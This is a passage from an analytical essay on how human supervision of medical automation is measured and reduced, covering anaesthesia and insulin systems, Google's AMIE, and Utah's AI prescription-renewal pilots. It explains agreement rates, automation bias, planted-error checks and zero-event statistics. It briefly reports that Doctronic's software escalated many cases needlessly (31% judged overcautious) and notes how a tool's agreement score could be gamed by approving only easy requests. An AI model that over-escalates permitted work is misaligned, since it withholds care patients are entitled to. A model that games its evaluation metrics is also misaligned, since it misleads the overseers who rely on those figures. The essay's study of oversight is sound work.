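The restriction probably hurt the economic case for Sedasys more than it helped safety. Carl Noback, medical director of an anaesthesia services company, told Gapinski that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a case, against $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider. But insurers typically paid the anaesthesia provider separately, while the clinic had to cover Sedasys supplies from its fixed payment for the procedure. A clinic could therefore pay up to $200,000 for the machine and then earn less on each case. The restriction also kept the machine out of clinics with no anaesthetist on site, where it would have changed the most. Hospitals that already had an anaesthetist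 could use the machine, but they still needed the anaesthetist in the building.

According to *Case study*, a summary by NCSES, the US science statistics agency, Ethicon launched Sedasys in October 2014 and abandoned it in March 2016 because of weak demand and opposition from anaesthesiologists. Ethicon denied that safety played a part. The payment rules alone might have made the machine fail, so the failure cannot be blamed entirely on the restriction. Still, the restriction made Sedasys harder to sell, and Ethicon had to use the revenue from those sales to pay for the evidence that might get the restriction lifted.

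### From the ward to the bedroom

Automated insulin delivery got further than automated propofol delivery. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts an insulin pump. Researchers moved the supervisor away in steps, which was easier because harm takes longer to develop than with propofol.

Roman Hovorka's group in Cambridge, England, began testing its insulin-dosing algorithm overnight on children and teenagers in a research ward. In the trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2010, the algorithm calculated a new insulin rate every 15 minutes, and a nurse made every change to the pump by hand.

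The same year, a Boston group led by Steven Russell and Edward Damiano reported on a system that automatically gave 11 adults in hospital both insulin and glucagon for 27 hours. Five of them had low blood sugar that needed treatment. These five absorbed insulin more slowly than the rate set in the algorithm, so it gave more before earlier doses had taken full effect. When the researchers lengthened the absorption time in the algorithm and repeated the test, the lows stopped, though average glucose rose somewhat. Staff at the bedside could treat each low with carbohydrate as it happened, but at home the same fault might have affected someone asleep and alone.

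Trials then moved to hotels. In 2013, Boris Kovatchev of the University of Virginia and his colleagues published a study of 20 patients who ran the system themselves from a smartphone for 42 hours, with the algorithm in control for the last 28. The American participants stayed in hotels or guest houses, and the Italian and French participants split their time between hospital and hotel. Staff no longer had to approve anything, but they followed the readings over a mobile or wireless connection and stayed on site to respond if patients needed help.

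Trials at diabetes camps extended the testing to children and to nights after exercise. In 2013, Moshe Phillip's group reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 56 campers aged 10 to 18 in three countries. Each camper spent one night on the automated system and one on an ordinary pump with a sensor. Glucose fell below 63 mg/dL seven times on the automated nights and 22 times on the ordinary pump nights. A camp is a good place for this test because a day of exercise makes low glucose more likely at night, and the medical staff sleep close enough to reach a camper within ten minutes.

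At home, the patient or a relative took over as supervisor. In a study that the Cambridge group and its partners reported in 2015, 58 people used the system at home for 12 weeks without close supervision. Three episodes of severe low blood sugar occurred during that phase, all while the system was switched off. By then, the rules for intervening were those of ordinary diabetes care. At an alarm, the patient eats about 15 grams of fast-acting sugar and checks again after 15 minutes. If the patient is unconscious, somebody gives glucagon. If the sensor drops out, the pump returns to a preset rate. The FDA approved the first such system for sale, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016, after a three-month trial in 124 people. What that trial could show about rare harms depends on how many patient-days it covered.

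Sedasys never reached that last step, and a sedated patient could not have supervised her own sedation anyway. A patient getting a prescription refill is awake, but she cannot feel her potassium rising and has no sensor to warn her.

### A physician watching the chat

Google has tried two forms of supervision for AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. In one, described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a physician reviewed AMIE's work after the conversation. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE took the history by text while a second program checked each reply and removed any advice specific to the patient. AMIE then drafted a clinical note and a message with a diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician with at least five years' experience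 read both alongside the transcript, made any edits she wanted, and either released the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

AMIE took better histories and proposed better plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians who were also barred from giving advice. The decisions after review were also better, and the reviews took less time than full consultations had in earlier AMIE research. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the results probably understate the clinicians' abilities, because they do not normally work this way.

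This arrangement gives the physician more time to catch bad advice, because the patient doesn't see a wrong diagnosis while it awaits review. But her illness may get worse during the wait. In one output reproduced in the paper, AMIE's note failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care. A real patient in that position needs a quick review more than a thorough one. The patients in the study were actors, so a delay could not harm them.

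Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried live supervision with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. The patients had urgent care appointments within the next five days. AMIE interviewed each of them by text and told them about possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. One of seven trained physicians watched each chat on a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, with orders to interrupt for any of four reasons:

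- an immediate concern that the patient might harm herself or others
- significant distress caused by the chat
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

The team started with ten patients, then paused recruitment and read all the transcripts to check that the supervision worked. They changed nothing and continued to 100 completed chats, none of which the supervisors stopped. After each chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call and corrected any mistakes, so a mistake could mislead someone for only minutes.

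Although the stop count was zero, the supervisors spoke up about clinical matters three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come. The first two are the kind of intervention one would want from a supervisor, but the stop count leaves them out. Two other chats ended early because the patient turned out to have a concern that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health.

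The patients were also at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. No participant needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE and its supervisor would have acted in time. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that patients who knew a physician was watching may have behaved differently. Halfway through, the team replaced the underlying model with a faster one because of delays, so the 100 chats cover two versions of the tool. The patients' own clinicians provided a later check, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit.

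### How many patients one supervisor can cover

Assigning one physician to each chat is a good way to learn about a chatbot, but it does not save physicians' time. Other programmes have each physician supervise more chats. Brodeur and colleagues describe Alan Health's chatbot Mo, for which a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes. This lets one physician follow several conversations, provided that no reply can do serious harm within that time.

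If a supervisor has to spot errors herself, her attention limits how many chats she can cover. A physician who checks ten chats in turn, for a minute each, leaves each one unwatched for nine minutes at a time. The physicians watching AMIE made three remarks in 100 chats, but each was following a single conversation. A physician following ten might have missed the errors, so the low count doesn't show that one supervisor could cover that many.

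If alarms do the noticing, the limit is the chance that two patients need help at once. Take a camp where each child has a one in four chance of a low during an eight-hour night, and each low keeps the doctor busy for 20 minutes. A given child then needs her about 1% of the time. If p is that share and N is the number of children, and the lows are independent, the chance that at least two need her at a given moment is:

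1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N − 1)

The last column of the table gives the chance that a child who needs help finds the doctor already busy, which is 1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1).

| Children per doctor | Two or more need help at a given moment | A child who needs help finds the doctor busy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 17% |
| 50 | 9% | 39% |

The last column is the one that matters to the child, though a manager looking at the middle column might be comfortable giving one doctor 20 children. Even with ten children, the doctor can expect two or three lows a night, and on about one night in five somebody will have to wait. A second doctor makes a large difference, because the chance that a child in a group of ten finds both busy is about 0.3%.

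The time condition also determines whether a wait is acceptable. A wait of up to 20 minutes can exceed the ten minutes available to respond to low blood sugar. Almost any wait is too long for a patient who has stopped breathing, yet the FDA's restriction on Sedasys set no limit on how many rooms one anaesthetist could cover. A refill reviewer can have dozens of cases waiting, provided she reaches each one in time.

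The calculation also assumes that patients get into trouble independently, but often they don't. Ten children who played in the same football match may all have low blood sugar that night. A faulty software update could set off every alarm within the hour, leaving nine children waiting while the doctor treated one. Adding doctors to cover such cases is expensive, and it is cheaper to have each device switch to a safe setting without the doctor, as the insulin pump does when it returns to its preset rate.

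## What agreement rates and incident counts show

After a supervised period, somebody has to decide from the figures collected whether the tool needs less review. After Utah's medical board called for the suspension of the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce invited the board to look at how often physicians agreed with the software and how often it escalated cases. Two months later, the American College of Physicians (2026) told the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the software is safe to use independently. It wanted evaluators also to check whether the software misses significant problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

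The College is right about agreement rates, and most of the reasons come down to simple arithmetic.

### Seven measures

| Measure | What it can detect | How soon | How it can improve while care stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Decisions that a reviewer would have made differently | Same day | Reviewers read less carefully, or patients bring simpler cases |
| Overrides | Particular faults, if reviewers record their reasons | Same day | Rejecting a decision takes more clicks than accepting it |
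| Severity of disagreements | Whether the rejected decisions could have hurt anyone | Days to weeks | The raters become more lenient |
| Escalations | Overcaution or recklessness | Same day | The company changes a threshold |
| Missed hard stops | Broken safety rules | Seconds | The programme writes fewer rules |
| Near misses | Errors that did no harm | Days if somebody caught them, often never if not | Staff stop reporting |
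| Patient outcomes | Harm and benefit | Days to years | The programme loses touch with patients who did badly |

The override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate, but a programme can learn much more by reading each override. If reviewers reject ten renewals because a potassium test is missing, the tool has a fault that somebody can fix, whereas if they do so for ten unrelated reasons, the reviewers may just differ in their habits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* tells companies to describe the disputed cases in their public reports, though only at a high level.

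An override can also be the reviewer's mistake. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model alone had a better AUROC than 78% of them, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. A programme that counts every override against the tool will sometimes record the tool's correct decisions as errors, so someone other than the reviewer has to settle the disputed cases.

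Rating disagreements by severity distinguishes a disagreement about a vitamin from one about a blood thinner. But only disagreements get rated, so if the tool and the reviewer both overlook a dangerous drug interaction, nobody rates that case.

A tool that escalates 5% of cases could be excellent or dangerous. To tell which, the programme has to know how many escalations were necessary and how many approved cases should have been escalated. Doctronic's physicians thought 31% of its escalations were overcautious. They also wanted more information on 9% of the renewals that the software recommended, so in effect it failed to escalate those cases.

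Missed hard stops are the quickest and least debatable measure, because a separate program can check every order against a written rule before the pharmacy opens it. But the check usually relies on the same records as the tool, so it doesn't log a miss caused by a drug being absent from those records.

Near-miss counts depend on people's willingness to report. A rise may mean that the tool has become worse or that reviewers have started looking harder. If a programme treats every rise as bad news, people will soon report fewer near misses.

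Patient outcomes matter most, but they take time to appear and vary by chance. If 50 of every 1,000 patients on these drugs would go into hospital within three months without the tool, chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about seven, so five extra admissions caused by the tool would not stand out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has left most outcome measures for later phases, once it knows more about safety. Waiting makes sense for measuring benefits, but it means the decision to end prospective review will probably rest on the faster measures.

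### 1,000 renewals, 20 of them dangerous

Suppose 1,000 people ask for prescription renewals, and 20 of the requests are dangerous because of a new drug interaction or an overdue test. One tool approves every request. Another escalates 18 of the 20 dangerous requests, but also 60 of the safe ones.

| | Rubber stamp | Cautious tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests approved | 20 | 2 |
| Safe requests escalated | 0 | 60 |
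| Agreement on all requests, if the reviewer catches every error | 98.0% | 93.8% |
| Agreement on all requests, if the reviewer misses half of the dangerous approvals | 99.0% | 93.9% |
| Agreement on approvals only, if the reviewer catches every error | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The tool that approves every request approves ten times as many dangerous requests as the other tool, but it still has the higher agreement rate because 980 of the 1,000 cases are easy and only 20 are dangerous. Its agreement rate rises further if a careless reviewer approves some of the dangerous requests too.

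If the agreement rate counts only approvals, as Doctronic's 91% does, the more cautious tool scores higher. But a company could then raise its score by having the tool approve only the easiest requests and send the rest to physicians.

A pass mark does not solve this. In its first stage, Legion's tool must reach over 98% agreement on 250 requests. On average, 250 requests include five dangerous ones, but the number varies. The rubber stamp would pass if the reviewer caught four or fewer, which would happen about 44% of the time with a perfect reviewer and about 89% of the time with one who misses half of the dangerous approvals. The agreement test alone would therefore often pass the rubber stamp, although no real company would submit a tool this crude, and Legion's has mandatory handovers for the worst problems.

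A better figure is the share of dangerous requests that the tool escalates, which is 0% for the rubber stamp and 90% for the cautious tool. This share is harder to measure because someone has to find the dangerous requests without relying on the tool, and 20 requests are too few for a precise estimate.

Errors are especially hard to find when the reviewer reads only what the tool collected, as Doctronic's physicians did. If that material omits the fact that a patient taking lisinopril also takes spironolactone, the software and the physician both approve the renewal, and the programme counts an agreement. The agreement rate cannot detect this error, even if ordinary refills are no safer in this respect, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues.

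The result also depends on what counts as agreement. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) quotes figures from Doctronic's telehealth study. By those figures, the software and the clinician disagreed on the most likely diagnosis but counted as agreeing on treatment in at least 18% of cases. This may be harmless, since many minor illnesses get the same advice, or the study may have defined a matching plan loosely. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the study's figures convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely.

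### How often doctors disagree with each other

Utah expects each company's public reports to compare reviewers' rate of disagreement with the AI to a measured rate of disagreement between human reviewers. This is probably because physicians can reasonably make different choices, such as whether a patient needs a blood test now or in three months. If two physicians agree on only 91% of renewals, a tool that has to reach 98% agreement with its reviewers must imitate their individual habits.

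Doctronic's figures allow a rough estimate of this baseline. Out of 100 renewals that the software recommended, the reviewing physician questioned nine, and a second physician also questioned about three of those nine. If both physicians question renewals at the same rate, the second would have questioned about six that the first accepted. The two physicians would then disagree on about 12 renewals, while the software disagreed with the reviewing physician on nine. This fits the State of Utah's summary that clinicians agree with the software as often as with each other.

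The software approved all 100 of these renewals, so a tool that approves everything would have had the same agreement rate. The software could disagree with a physician only when the physician objected, whereas either of two physicians can object to a renewal the other approves. If a second physician upholds fewer than half of the first one's objections, a tool that approves everything will agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other.

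Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by discounting the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is about 0.27 for the two physicians and zero for a system that approves every request. Doctronic's software escalated 28% of all requests, so it does not approve everything, but a fair comparison would also have two physicians judge the same requests.

The second physician also has to work independently. Doctronic's second physician saw only renewals that a colleague had questioned, and presumably knew this. To measure the baseline properly, a company would have to send a random sample of all requests to two physicians without showing either one the other's answer.

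Even a well-measured baseline leaves out how serious the disagreements are. Physicians might disagree with each other on 9% of renewals, always over trivial matters, while a tool disagrees with them on 9% and makes a few potentially fatal mistakes. The baseline also leaves out errors that everyone makes, and the way a software fault tends to repeat from patient to patient.

### The errors that review hides

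Suppose a tool makes a harmful error in 1 of every 100 cases and reviewers catch 95% of these errors. An error then reaches a patient in 1 of every 2,000 cases. The chance that 1,000 cases pass without one is 0.9995^1,000, or about 61%, so a clean record is the most likely result. Once review ends, every error reaches a patient. About ten would be expected in the next 1,000 cases, 20 times as many as with review.

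The same clean record could come from a much better tool with weaker reviewers:

| Tool's error rate | Share of errors caught | Chance that 1,000 cases pass without an error reaching a patient | Errors caught in 1,000 cases, on average | Errors per 1,000 cases once review ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 61% | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 61% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 in 2,000 | None | 61% | 0 | 0.5 |

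An incident count cannot distinguish these tools, though one of them will harm 20 times as many patients as another when it works alone. The better the reviewers are, the more a clean record under review overstates how safe the tool would be without them. If reviewers catch a share c of the errors, ending review multiplies the rate at which errors reach patients by 1/(1 − c), which is ten times for reviewers who catch 90% and 100 times for reviewers who catch 99%.

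A tool can have no reported incidents even when its errors reach patients, because most of those errors go unnoticed. If one in ten of them causes harm that somebody reports, the tool in the top row has about a 95% chance of completing 1,000 supervised cases without a reported harm.

The number of caught errors does distinguish the three tools, so a programme should count each one as a failure of the tool, as if it had reached a patient. This takes almost no staff time, but it makes the tool look worse and gives the company a reason to argue that a particular error was only a difference of opinion. A paid adjudicator who works for neither the company nor the reviewer can settle most of these arguments.

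The Utah Department of Commerce declined to suspend the Doctronic pilot because a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. This review is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it also means that a first phase without incidents is weak evidence for starting the second.

### How well reviewers catch errors

The 95% in the example is probably generous, given what several experiments have found about the size of automation bias.

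The most relevant randomised trial is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It ran from June to August 2025 and gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had deliberately altered to include errors in three of the six cases. Participants did not have to use the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

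Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the sound-advice group and 73.3% in the flawed-advice group, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. Half of the flawed-advice group's cases came with correct advice, so the drop in the main score in the other half was probably about twice the average, or about 28 points.

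The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the 28-point gap may reflect help that the group given flawed advice never received, rather than harm from that advice. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT-4o, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But the researchers wrote the errors in this trial themselves, and it measured how physicians responded to them. Physicians might find a better model's rare errors harder to catch, since they would have more reason to trust it.

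*From model failure to system harm* summarises an earlier randomised study of 457 clinicians, in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this loss.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when they were given wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures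 were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every radiologist saw both kinds of suggestion, so the experiment compared each group with itself and had no separate control group.

The opening run of correct answers resembles a supervised period, in which a reviewer may see hundreds of sound decisions before a bad one. But the 30% share of wrong suggestions is unrealistically high, because a tool that was wrong that often would never come close to independent use. Reviewers would probably be less watchful when errors are rarer.

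Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites its sources, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

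When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The citations may not account for the whole gap, because they weren't assigned at random and the questions with persuasive citations may have been harder. A tidy medication list can similarly persuade a refill reviewer to approve a renewal even when a drug is missing from the list.

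Checking such a list properly means calling the patient or finding another record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its answer is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often. Seniority may help a good deal. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation in breast imaging, more advanced training greatly reduced the odds of automation bias. The study involved only about 20 residents, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm the result.

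All of these experiments used invented cases, test questions or simulated advice. Physicians may check more carefully when they are responsible for a real patient, or less carefully at the end of a long queue. A programme therefore has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate rather than rely on these figures.

The agreement rate will not show whether reviewers are missing many of the tool's errors. If the tool errs in one of every 100 cases and reviewers reject only its errors, agreement is 99.05% when they catch 95% of the errors. When they catch only 65%, agreement rises to 99.35%, even though seven times as many errors reach patients.

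### Ways to get better figures

If a reviewer records her own decision before she sees the tool's, the programme gets an agreement rate that the tool's answer has not influenced and a record of every time she changed her mind. Bad advice can still mislead her. Chanda and colleagues used this order, and their physicians abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. Recording her decision first also helps little if her only information is the interview that the tool conducted.

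The main drawback is time, because she has to work through each case as if the tool did not exist. At five minutes each, reviewing a random 100 of 1,000 renewals takes a little over eight hours. Reviewing all of them takes 83 hours, which removes most of the reason for having the tool.

It is less clear whether this order is also better for patients. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which clinicians used AI either as a first opinion or as a second opinion after their own. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A meta-analysis of 52 studies, described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their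 own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. A programme might therefore use the blind order on a sample of cases, for measurement, and let reviewers see everything in the other cases.

The programme can measure the catch rate directly by slipping made-up cases with a planted mistake into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 90%, so ending review would raise the rate of errors reaching patients about tenfold. But the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 78% to 97%, so the true increase could be from fivefold to thirtyfold.

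Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and the programme needs a reliable block so that no fake order reaches a pharmacy. The fake orders also have to look real, or reviewers will learn to spot them. More seriously, the programme can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. A team that never considered file formats would not have planted the fault that ruined the Toronto kidney model.

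A second reviewer who sees neither the tool's answer nor the first reviewer's can find unplanned errors. Comparing the two independent lists also gives an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one physician finds eight errors in 1,000 cases, another finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second physician found half of the first one's errors, so she probably found about half of all errors, which puts the total at about 12. Together they found ten, so about two remain.

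This method roughly doubles the cost of review. It also assumes that the physicians miss different things. If both work from records that don't list spironolactone, they will overlook the same patients, and the estimate will be too low.

Of these methods, only following patients' outcomes can reveal an error that the tool and every reviewer made. The programme can telephone patients after a week, or link its log to hospital and laboratory records. Waiting for hospital admissions is slow, but a blood test can reveal some errors before they do harm. Testing potassium in 100 randomly chosen patients whose lisinopril the tool had renewed would show how many had a dangerous level, whatever their medication lists contained. This would require staff time, patients' consent, 100 blood draws and, for a fair comparison, a similar group whose refills came from a clinic.

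### Silent trials

A programme can estimate how much a tool influences clinicians by running a silent trial, which is free of automation bias, before prospective review. If clinicians agree with the tool in 88% of cases when they cannot see its answers and in 95% of similar cases when they can, the extra seven points come from clinicians changing their decisions. Those changes will include both corrections and mistakes.

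Someone still has to establish who was right, and the clinician's own decision is a poor standard for judging that. If a hurried clinic renews nearly every prescription, a tool that approves everything will look excellent. A tool that notices a drug interaction the clinician missed will appear to be wrong.

When a clinician refuses a prescription that the tool would have renewed, the patient does not take the tablets, so nobody can observe whether they would have hurt her. The tool may be most dangerous in these cases, and researchers have to rely on expert opinion to assess them.

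A silent trial cannot show whether reviewers would catch the tool's errors or whether a physician would respond to an escalation in time. It also gives patients no chance to learn which answers get them a refill.

Running the tool silently also creates an ethical problem. A researcher may find that the tool flagged a dangerous drug combination that the clinician missed, and can hardly let the patient take it. The trial therefore needs a rule for when to issue a warning and enough staff to review the tool's output while a warning would still help. Each warning changes what happens to that patient, so the trial can no longer observe how the patient would have done without it.

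After prospective review begins, a programme can keep some of the benefits of a silent trial by hiding the tool's answer on one request in ten, chosen at random, and leaving the whole decision to a clinician. Each of these requests takes as much of the clinician's time as an ordinary refill, but together they provide an agreement rate free of automation bias and a comparison group for patient outcomes.

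## How many cases or months without an incident are enough

A clean record never rules out risk entirely, and the amount of risk that could remain depends mainly on the number of cases. If a tool makes a dangerous error in one of every 100 renewals, there is an 8% chance that 250 renewals will include none. The arithmetic is the same for injuries, near misses and errors that a reviewer caught, but a programme has to choose which to count before it starts.

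### The rule of three

Suppose each case has the same probability p of an error and the cases are independent. The probability that n cases in a row go well is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that a clean record cannot rule out, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made it widely known with a 1983 article in JAMA, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975. If the true error rate is above 3/n, n cases will pass without an error less than 5% of the time.

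| Cases | 95% upper limit after no events | After one event | After two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.021% |

For larger samples, one event changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two events change it to 6.3. A hospital that wanted a limit of 0.3% and found one error in its first 1,000 cases would need about 580 more clean cases to get back to 0.3%. (Statistical software often prints a two-sided interval, which puts the upper limit after no events at 3.7/n.)

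Surgeons have made the mistake that the rule guards against. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the risk still ranged from 0.4%, for a series of about 750 patients, to 12%, for a series of about 25. Some surgeons had already called the keyhole operation "the method of choice", which Eypasch and colleagues considered premature or even irresponsible based on a single study.

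The rule also applies to subgroups, such as the 250 prescriptions Utah requires in each medication group. If all nine of Doctronic's drug classes finished with no dangerous renewals, the 2,250 cases together would give an upper limit of 0.13% on the rate of such renewals. For anticoagulants alone, the limit would still be 1.2%, or one dangerous renewal in 83. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that it requires more evidence for higher risks, yet it requires 250 prescriptions for every group, whether the drugs are vitamins or anticoagulants.

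### When 1,000 cases count for fewer

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, about any claim of zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. If a programme finds only a share d of the errors, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d), so 1,000 clean cases count as 500 when reviewers find half of the errors.

Repeat patients also reduce the number of independent cases. If 250 prescriptions went to 150 people, and errors depend mostly on something about the person, such as a missing diagnosis, the effective sample is closer to 150 than to 250. If a fault depends on the software's environment, as with the file format in Toronto, the effective sample can be far smaller still.

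The rule is also of little use for events that would happen anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the researchers could have claimed a rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size. A refill programme that counts hospital admissions has the same problem, but zero is a reasonable hope if it counts renewals that a physician would have stopped.

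Another complaint about the rule of three is that it gives a worst case, when people often want a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as the best guess after no events in n cases. In one of their examples, a national audit found that 1% of sepsis cases ended in a preventable death. A hospital changed its procedures and then had no such deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, which is too high to claim an improvement. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the risk fell.

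The second conclusion goes too far, because if the hospital had changed nothing and its risk of death had stayed at 1%, it would still have had about a 61% chance of no deaths in 50 patients. The best guess is useful for weighing a risk against a benefit, but it can't show that a new procedure is safer than the old one.

### Patient-days and calendar months

Some risks build up with time rather than with each decision. An insulin pump, for example, can fail at any moment, so exposure is best measured in patient-days or patient-years. The rule of three also applies here. If no events occur in T patient-years, the 95% upper limit is 3/T events per patient-year.

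The MiniMed 670G trial shows how little a clean record of this kind can rule out. *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System* (Bergenstal, Garg and colleagues, 2016) reports no severe low blood sugar and no ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). The text reprinted by Diabetes Research Connection gives a total of 12,389 patient-days, or 33.9 patient-years, so the upper limit for each complication is 3/33.9, or about 9 per 100 patient-years. The pump was in automatic mode for a median of 87% of the time, and counting only that time would raise the limit to about 10.

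A much larger study later found a difference that this trial had little chance of detecting. The German Center for Diabetes Research's *Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) summarises registry data on 13,922 patients aged 2 to 20. Ketoacidosis occurred 1.74 times per 100 patient-years with automated pumps and 0.96 times with pumps that patients adjusted themselves. A trial of 33.9 patient-years would have had no cases about 55% of the time at the higher rate and about 72% of the time at the lower rate, so the absence of cases hardly helps to distinguish the two rates.

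The registry patients were younger than those in the trial and were not randomly assigned to a pump, so part of the difference may come from who chose which device. Patients on automated pumps also had fewer hypoglycaemic comas (0.62 against 0.91 per 100 patient-years). Randomised trials also suggest more ketoacidosis with automated pumps, but the evidence is weak. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a meta-analysis, reports eight cases, seven of them in the automated groups. Its rate ratio is 2.24 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42), but that interval seems too narrow for eight cases.

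A total of patient-days can also hide how briefly each person was observed. If 12,389 people had each worn the pump for one day, the total and the upper limit would have been the same, but the trial could not have revealed any harm that takes a week to develop.

This problem is worse for refills. Too high a dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, can take months or longer to disturb the heart rhythm or thin the bones. If only 10% of such harms appear within a month, following 1,000 patients for a month provides about as much evidence as following 100 long enough for all of them to appear, and the upper limit on the harm rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. Adding another 1,000 patients would lower it to 1.5%, but waiting for more of the harms to appear would help more and cost less. Three months of follow-up can't reveal a harm that takes at least six months to appear, however many patients are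 included.

The minimum wait is the time needed to enrol enough patients plus the time the slowest important harm takes to appear in the last patient enrolled. Some risks also depend on the season. Diuretics are more dangerous in a heatwave, so a pilot that runs from November to March has not tested that risk properly. Waiting too long is also a problem, because the company may update the software in the meantime, leaving the early cases as evidence about an older version.

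### Pass marks and luck

A mediocre tool can meet an agreement threshold by luck, just as it can have a clean record by luck. Suppose a hospital will reduce review if physicians agree with at least 95 of 100 decisions. A tool with a true agreement rate of 90% will pass about 6% of the time. The table also includes the two thresholds that Legion's software must reach.

| True agreement | At least 95 of 100 | Over 98% of 250 | Over 99% of 1,000 |
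|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 95% | 62% | 0.5% | Almost never |
| 97% | 92% | 13% | Almost never |
| 98% | 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | Over 99% | 89% | 46% |

Legion's pass marks are strict enough that a weak tool has very little chance of passing by luck. A good tool can also fail, since one with a true agreement rate of 99% would fail the second test more than half the time.

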